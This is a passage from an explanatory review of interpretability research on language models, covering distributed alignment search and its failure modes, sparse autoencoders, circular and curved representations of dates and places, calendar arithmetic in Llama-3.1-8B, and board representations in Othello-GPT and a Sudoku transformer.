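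The researcher must also choose k, the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, replaced the manual search for k with a learned mask. Choosing the algorithm is harder. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, explains that researchers can compare several candidates for the same task, such as different ways to decide whether a number lies between two others. But Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can align with the same network, so a perfect IIA doesn't single out one of them. A low IIA is evidence against the algorithm only if the search was good enough and the variable lies along straight directions.

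### When the map is too flexible

If a network may encode variables non-linearly, it seems natural to allow more general maps. A researcher can transform the vector with any reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers and transform back. When the function is a rotation, this gives the same result as the formula above.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the function is unrestricted, *any* algorithm for a task aligns with *any* network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some state of each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Intuitively, if every input has its own state, an unrestricted function can work like a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs from their states and supply a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.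 Newman's problem therefore also affects this causal test, which was supposed to prevent it.

Their experiments show that this danger arises in practice. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it must continue with "Juana". The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

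Even the non-linear maps stayed near chance for an algorithm that copies the first object in the equality task. The previously successful map also failed when the test sentences about people like Juana used names absent from training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on such failures. They accept that such a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map does give control over the network. But they argue that an implementation *explains* behaviour only if it helps predict what the network does with new inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

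This reply seems right, but it means the result depends heavily on the choice of test examples. New sentences about the same names are too easy a test. For Anna's story, the test should include objects, containers and wordings that were not used to learn the map.

A simpler reply is to allow only linear maps. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also create false variables, which they call parasite features. Suppose that a state contains a number g, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and a number n, which leads to a singular verb when negative and a plural verb when positive. "The man" and "the woman" both have n = −1. Now describe each state with two new numbers:

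u = 2g + n
v = g

The man has u = −3 and v = −1, and the woman has u = 1 and v = 1. If we copy only u from the woman to the man and convert back, g is still −1, but n = u − 2v = 3, so the model produces a plural verb. It looks as if gender controls the verb, when in fact the map has read one property and written to another. (Copying along a single direction halfway between g and n would have raised n only to 0.)

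The researchers used maps of roughly this kind, a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, to make a subject's gender control the number of the verb in pythia-1b. They also found what looked like the "carry the one" step of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. When they copied "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the model answered 81 instead of 91. But removing the two directions involved only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore barely relies on these directions for such sums, though it may represent the carry somewhere else.

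Makelov and colleagues had earlier described such illusions, in which an intervention joins a property the network doesn't use to a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't misleading just because it uses directions that later layers don't use. That reply doesn't remove the problem, because parasite features can arise even when the model normally uses the pathway. A better check is to move the state around the two-dimensional space and watch the output. For ordinary subject–verb agreement in pythia-1b, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could be aligned with the one that changed the verb, but in the parasitic cases the two were at right angles.

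### Sparse autoencoders and curved concepts

Probes and DAS require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It computes a list of mostly zero activations z from the vector x and rebuilds x from a learned dictionary D:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zD

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and D to make x̂ close to x while keeping few items of z active. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate each item. If one item is active whenever the text describes a key as being inside something, that suggests the model encodes containment, but showing that the model uses this encoding requires an intervention.

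Each dictionary item is a single direction, but the days of the week may lie on a loop and dates on a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how dictionary items represent such shapes. In the best case, a small fixed group of items spans the space that contains the curve, and their activations trace it out. Alternatively, different items may each cover a short stretch. The paper calls the intermediate case dilution, in which many overlapping items jointly represent the shape and no small group accounts for all of it.

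Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. These autoencoders preserved the geometry, but no single item revealed it, and the items did not form compact groups. For each concept, the reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added items well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. On the curve of years, most of the autoencoders had some items that followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

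Bhalla and colleagues had some success grouping the items afterwards by whether they were active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements. Comparing the items' directions did not work, because items that cover different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. They regard the grouping as a workaround, because items that respond to several things blur the groups. An ordered concept may therefore be present even when a search through single items finds no sign of it.

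### Testing many-valued concepts side by side

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods for finding concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They used Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. Each method yields some shape in activation space, such as a line, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers sampled points s from the shape and moved the model's state h towards them while it answered unrelated prompts:

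h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Another language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, stayed fluent and followed the prompt. The benchmark combines these three scores with a fourth, for how varied the mentions were, into a total between 0 and 2. For example, a good representation of animals should produce only animals, including some that aren't mammals.

| Method, on Gemma-3-1B | Mean score over the concepts |
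|---|---|
| Flat subspace through the concept's mean, from differences between values | 1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 |
| Single direction, from a difference in means | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best-matching items | 0.99 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |

Subspaces did better than single directions, but random points around the right centre sometimes did surprisingly well too. In those cases, much of the advantage came from the centre rather than from the directions that the methods had found, but random points did much worse in the other three models. The effect of the centre also makes the low score for sparse autoencoders hard to interpret. Appapogu and colleagues centred their samples for the autoencoders on zero rather than on the concept's mean, which may partly explain the score.

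For the concept of days, they also fitted a closed curve through the mean state for each day. It scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, the best result for that model, and 1.73 in Qwen-3.5-4B, where only prompting did better. In their summary, they rank the curve first overall, but in Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71, lower than all five methods that fitted a flat subspace through the concept's mean. Prompting scored highest there, at 1.86.

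A more basic limitation for measuring structural correspondence is that the benchmark gives a shape a higher score for producing many different days, whether or not each point produces the right one. A shape that placed Monday next to Thursday could score as well as one with the days in order. A test of the match would have to move the state from one day towards the next and check which day the model then names.

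| Method | What a good result shows | What it cannot show | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Distances among states resemble distances among things | That the model uses the distances; left from right | Shuffled labels; distances in the text |
| Linear probe | A property is readable along a direction | That the model uses the property | Random-label control task; new examples |
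| Activation patching | Information at one place affects the output | Which feature in the vector is responsible | Source texts that keep the property but change the wording |
| Steering | A direction can change the output in a predictable way | That it does so in ordinary runs | Random vectors of equal length; a check that states stay natural |
| Interchange interventions with DAS | Swapping a subspace has the effect that an algorithm predicts | That the algorithm is the only one that fits, or that the model needs the subspace | Random-weight models; new kinds of input; removal of the subspace |
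| Sparse autoencoder | Recurring features that nobody had to specify | That a concept is absent, or that one item is the whole concept | Grouping of items; interventions on the group |

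## Why do dates, places and colours form ordered shapes inside models, and are the shapes used?

Months follow one another in a cycle, years run along a line, and cities lie on a globe. Language models trained only on text arrange their internal representations of these things in similar shapes. Simple counts of how often words appear near each other explain much of this. Experimental results on whether the models use these shapes differ between tasks.

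### Colours, maps and calendars

The modest match between colour words and perceived colour mentioned earlier comes from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021). They did not expect the match to be complete, because people use colour words for more than naming colours and many things besides perception influence language.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. In Llama-2-70b, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places not used to train them, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. The score was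 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More flexible probes scored barely higher.

A probe could predict the locations of places well even if the model had no map. If Llama-2 had only a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn from its training labels where each country is and put every city at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries left out of the probe's training, while guessing would give 0.5. The probes placed a missing country in about the right direction but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence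 for a map, since the model might also have features for regions larger than countries.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent some units of time in circles. They grouped the dictionary items of sparse autoencoders by direction and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group put the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They argue that such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature because its two coordinates cannot vary separately, as latitude and longitude can. For example, a point on a circle of radius 1 whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second.

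The release dates that Modell studied in Llama 2-7b, for 29,503 songs, films and books, also lie along a curve.

### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same shapes in word embeddings. These are much simpler models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The researchers counted pairs within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and computed a score for each pair:

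M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) ÷ ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were placed independently. A score of 0 means the words appear near each other as often as chance predicts, and a positive score means they do so more often. Training then adjusts the vectors so that their dot products (multiply matching numbers and add the results) come close to these scores.

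The score for a pair of months or a pair of years depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, so January and March score about the same as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each season scores 1 with itself, 0.3 with each of its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. We can write the scores as a table with four rows and look for patterns of four numbers that the table merely rescales. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) for spring, summer, autumn and winter. The row for spring gives 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9. The row for summer gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the row for autumn gives −0.9, and the row for winter gives 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.9. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and the multiplier its eigenvalue. This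 table has four:

| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue | Coordinates of the four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.7 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.67, 0, −0.67, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 | 0, 0.67, 0, −0.67 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.35, −0.35, 0.35, −0.35 |

To get the coordinates, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each season's vector consists of its four coordinates, one from each row. The dot products of these vectors equal the original scores. For example, the dot product for spring and summer is 0.65² − 0.35² = 0.3.

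The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it does not separate them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 put spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The two eigenvalues are equal, so the seasons spread equally in both directions and lie in calendar order on a circle rather than an ellipse.

The circle also depends on neighbouring seasons scoring higher than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons scored 0.2, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.8, and the seasons would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, in no particular order. If opposite seasons scored 0.3 and neighbours 0.1, the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue after the constant one, and the main division would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

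The patterns in the table are samples of waves. The first is constant, the middle two are a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, and the last repeats twice a year. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for any evenly spaced cycle with translation symmetry, each coordinate of a word's vector varies as a wave with the word's position on the cycle. These waves are called Fourier modes.

### Ripples and readable coordinates

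The last row of the table also gives a small version of what researchers call ripples. Seen from above, the seasons form a circle, but spring and autumn sit 0.35 above its plane and summer and winter 0.35 below. With twelve months there are more waves, and the faster ones are weaker. In Wikipedia, the score for two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For that case, Karkada and colleagues derive the size of the wave that repeats n times a year:

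size of wave n ∝ 1 ÷ √(1 + (πnσ)²)

Here σ measures, in half-years, how slowly the association between months fades. If σ is 1, the second wave is 0.52 times as large as the first, and the third is 0.35 times. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a clean circle, while a plot in three dimensions also shows the ripples. Years do not wrap around, so their waves have slightly different frequencies and the curve stays open. The predicted shapes agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, although strictly speaking, the theory covers only word embeddings.

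The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude. A probe computes a weighted sum of coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position x that runs from −1 to 1 around a cycle:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

One wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, three for 83% and ten for 94%. So a probe can find latitude even if the model has no dedicated "latitude" direction. A map needs more waves than a timeline for the same accuracy because it has two dimensions.

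This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's results. When they restricted their probes to the strongest few directions in the activations, the probes needed far fewer directions to predict the order of places and dates accurately than to predict their actual values. They concluded that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe must convert into ours. We would expect the same result if the strongest directions are slow waves, because slow waves give only rough order, and fine position emerges as more directions are added.

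### Why removing the months from the counts leaves the circle

The circle of months does not seem to come only from sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues imitated the removal of those sentences by setting the score for every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when fitting the plane of the circle because it is also a verb.) The dot products between the months even came close to the removed scores.

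The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden time of year t, and give each word i a time tᵢ when it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is largest at 0 and falls as t moves away from tᵢ. Averaging over the year gives each pair of words a score that depends only on the gap between their times. A large part of the vocabulary then follows the same annual wave, so the wave is one of the strongest patterns in the table. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months, out of 625 million, barely affects the wave.

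The circle also depends on compression. Vectors of 25,000 numbers could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would be lost. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can hold only the strongest patterns, which include the annual wave. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, again without any scores between months. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work.

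### The world or the text?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence that models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Karkada and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because counts of word pairs, which are among the most superficial statistics, are enough to produce circles, timelines and rough maps.

The shapes also follow the text where the text and the world differ. Calendar years are all about equally long, but the curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which unusually many articles discuss. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so its internal states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. The strongest pattern in its representations of US state names separates two-token names, such as New York, from the others. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out when they compared the model's map with their prediction.

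On the other reading, the word counts have this structure because the world does. In Karkada and colleagues' explanation, the hidden variable is the time of year, which is not a property of words. Training recovers it from thousands of indirect clues, even without the direct evidence about months, roughly as we would expect of a system that learns about the world from text. Karkada and colleagues also write that models evidently develop "a form of perceptual grounding", such as a colour wheel.

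The two readings give the same origin for the shapes but differ on whether a match that arrives through text can count as a match with the world. The kinks at the wars slightly favour the first reading, because there the curve bends away from the calendar and towards what people write about. But the kinks are small, and the curve otherwise keeps the years in order.

Simple pair counts only partly explain what large models do. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, earlier studies that recovered geography from word statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, a change that fixed word vectors cannot produce.

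Models can also form new shapes while they process a prompt. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by a random walk on it. The model's internal states for the words came to form a grid too. Because the assignment was arbitrary, the model cannot have learned this arrangement from its training text. However, the order of the words in the prompt reflected the grid, so the result is also consistent with the view that models learn only the structure of text. Knowing where a shape came from is therefore not enough to tell whether the model uses the match between the shape and what it represents.

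### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the shapes affect what a model outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the model's states at layer 28 of 32, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, using the probability of each day and the probability left over for everything else. The model usually gives most of the probability to one day and some of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs also form a ring.

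If the two rings match, a longer way round one should correspond to a longer way round the other. The researchers compared distances along the output curve with distances along the activation curve, and also with straight-line distances between activations:

| Concept | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight lines | Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
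|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The gap is largest for ages. As with the invented corridor of rooms, values that are far apart along a bent path can be close together when measured in a straight line.

The last two columns come from interventions. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's state with each of 50 states in turn, along a path from the average state for one value to the average state for another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which they call "teleportation". At times, tokens unrelated to weekdays became more probable than any single day. The researchers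 also measured how far each path's outputs strayed from the curve of outputs that the model produces without intervention. On average, straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far as curved ones.

They also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for internal states that would produce it. These states followed the activation curve fairly well for weekdays, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures for ages were only 0.47 and 0.24.

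### Curves for estimated distributions

Unlike the day of the week, the mean and spread of a distribution can vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. A list might begin 533, 460, 689, 432. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the model had in effect estimated the mean and spread.

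The model's internal states formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread held at 100, and another as the spread varied with the mean held at 500. When both varied, the states formed a surface that the researchers could not reproduce by adding the two curves. Linear probes distinguished the means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish two nearby means worked less well the further away the other means were, as expected if the curve keeps changing direction.

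Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list. The model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly. Its estimate of the spread grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value, so for a while the model assigned probability to a much wider range of numbers.

One way to steer from a mean of 300 to one of 500 is to add half the difference between the average states for 300 and 700. This straight-line edit moved the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the spread closer to 100. The bend matters here because a straight-line edit to the mean also changes the spread, which the researcher meant to leave alone.

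### Seven days or one ring?

A smooth curve through seven points does not show that the model uses the parts of the curve between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, point out that Wurgaft and colleagues intervened near the output, where changes to the state affect the probabilities fairly directly. Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the network still has to process the change.

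The effect was then much less smooth. Gupta and colleagues moved the state for the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" around the ring in equal steps. The steps changed the output little near each day but a lot between days, and this contrast became sharper in later layers. The researchers also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the state at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL gave similar results, though in GPT-2 XL the pattern was clear mainly for movements around the ring.

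Earlier work suggests that states produced by ordinary text tend to lie in such insensitive regions, so the states between days may be ones that ordinary text doesn't normally produce. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that ordinary text produces a state. Part of the pattern also comes from the seven weekday tokens in the output, although a weaker version remained after they excluded those tokens.

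Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that, in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifts the state for Monday towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the ring encodes time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

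In a further test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving its representation of Wednesday halfway to that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A step of the same length in a direction off the ring of weekdays, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

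Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps on the ring either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of round the ring towards the other day. In ordinary web text, the states for a single weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift left seven separate clusters.

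The match with the week still holds, because the days lie in the right order and there is nothing between one day's name and the next for the model to represent. But these results undermine the idea that every point on a fitted curve stands for some value. Gupta and colleagues leave to future work whether the same is true of a continuous concept such as colour. Sarfati and colleagues' means do vary continuously, but the researchers steered the last layer's states, so their result doesn't show what earlier layers would do with states between the ones they observed.

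### Which shapes do models calculate with?

Even where steering works, the model may not use the relations within the shape to work anything out. The vector additions for capital cities that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in GPT-2 Medium are one candidate for such use. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a counting task by Gurnee and others, in which a language model uses a rippled curve of this kind to decide when to start a new line. Karkada and colleagues connect regularities like the vector additions with word counts too. If the counts depend on a few nearly independent yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, analogies like the one between "king" and "queen" follow. These analogies survive when researchers remove every sentence that contains both words of a pair.

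There is also some evidence that models use their representations of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b whose value correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted for the one song, one film and one book they tried.

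Calendar arithmetic is the most closely studied case. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also represented months and weekdays in circles but got nearly every question wrong, so a model can have these circles without being able to use them for arithmetic.

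To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers set the circular part of the state at the starting day or month to a chosen point, and the rest of that state to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole state, so the circle carries the information about the starting day or month that the model needs. The test doesn't show how the model uses that information. It may compute "six months after August" like a clock, by turning half a circle from August to February. Small transformers trained only on addition in a cycle use circular representations in roughly this way.

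Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead works out six months after August by first adding 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, to get 14. Later layers then turn 14 into February.

They used Distributed Alignment Search to find where the model combines the two inputs. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately at the last token, with an accuracy above 95%. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a variable for the answer appeared. The same happened at that layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

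When the researchers then copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have March as their answer, but copying their results produced different numbers. A 12-month circle could not distinguish these results, because 3 and 15 fall at the same point on it.

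The model's mistakes support the same explanation. When it gave the wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", copying its internal result into an ordinary addition problem still produced the correct total (30 here, since October is month 10) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

The addition itself uses circles, but these represent numbers. The model encodes a sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum of 14, the cycle of length 2 encodes that it is even, and the cycle of length 10 encodes its last digit, 4. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these cycles on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when they made the encoded signal ten times stronger than usual, which suggests that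 the model also encodes the sum in other ways.

They also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%. Switching off just the two that deal with whether the sum is odd or even made the model give more probability to answers one step away from the right one.

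The results of Engels and colleagues and of Feucht and colleagues are compatible. The point on the calendar circle at the word "August" identifies the month, so moving it changes the number that the model adds and therefore its answer. But this would also happen if the months were in a scrambled order on the circle, as long as later layers could still identify each month. The addition itself uses the relations between positions on the number circles, where the position for 14 follows from the positions for 6 and 8. So the model seems to use a correspondence with the structure of numbers, while its correspondence with the order of the months may be mostly a by-product of how people write.

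This conclusion covers one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model then gets from 14 to February, so the order of the months may still matter in that last step. At the final token, a circle for the answer becomes reliably readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

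## Do models trained on game records represent the board and its rules?

A world model has to change along with what it represents, and a game board changes with every move, so games are a good place to look for one. Researchers can check a language model's activations against the exact position, which a short program can compute after any sequence of moves. The model receives only the names of the moves, so if its activations match the board, it must have computed the board from them.

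*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) built on a 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues, in which a language model learned to predict legal chess moves with high accuracy. The model's predictions suggested that it kept track of the pieces, but the study did not look for a representation of the board in its activations.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move therefore changes squares other than the one it is named after, much as moving Anna's key changed the status of the blue box.

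Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input showed which squares are neighbours. Its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was 0.02%.

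They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes using these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

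A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then m = s × p is +1 when the disc is "mine", and because p² = 1, the disc's colour is s = m × p. A non-linear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and p, and no such sum equals the product in all four cases.

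To test whether the model uses this board, researchers edited it and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations gradually until their non-linear probe gave the desired reading. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer:

| Method | Errors per position after changing a disc's owner | Errors per position after erasing a disc |
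|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An error here is either an illegal move among the model's top predictions or a legal move missing from them. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which memorised games could not explain. The model's representation of the board therefore meets the conditions for an exploited correspondence. The model's predictions depend on it, and because the rules define legal moves in terms of the board, the match between the representation and the board helps explain why the predictions are right.

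In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models they had trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to apply one general rule to the whole board. Attention heads in its first layer transmit information about which squares the players have used, so a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after this attention step. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped.

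Neurons that each handle a small pattern do much of the remaining computation. Lin and colleagues (2024) described one that detects when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, these trees predicted the activity of 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7.

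They also switched off the neurons that respond when one particular line of discs makes a square legal. Excluding squares in and around the centre, this cut the square's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different line did. The difference supports the trees' descriptions, but the low 7.7% figure means that other parts of the model usually predict the move too.

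Many small rules can together keep an accurate representation of the board up to date, so such a "bag of heuristics" is compatible with a world model of the board, although researchers sometimes present the two as alternatives. It is harder to reconcile with a model of the game's rules. A person learns once that trapped discs change colour, while Othello-GPT seems to have learned much of this separately for different squares and directions.

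Some predictions do not depend on the complete board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the game continues, fewer squares are empty and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

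### Sudoku and the wrong question

Othello-GPT's representation has one entry for each square. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a different organisation in a model that solves Sudoku. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on written solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, in which each token names a cell and the digit that goes there. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

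They trained three families of linear probes on the activations at the marker that ends the list of clues:

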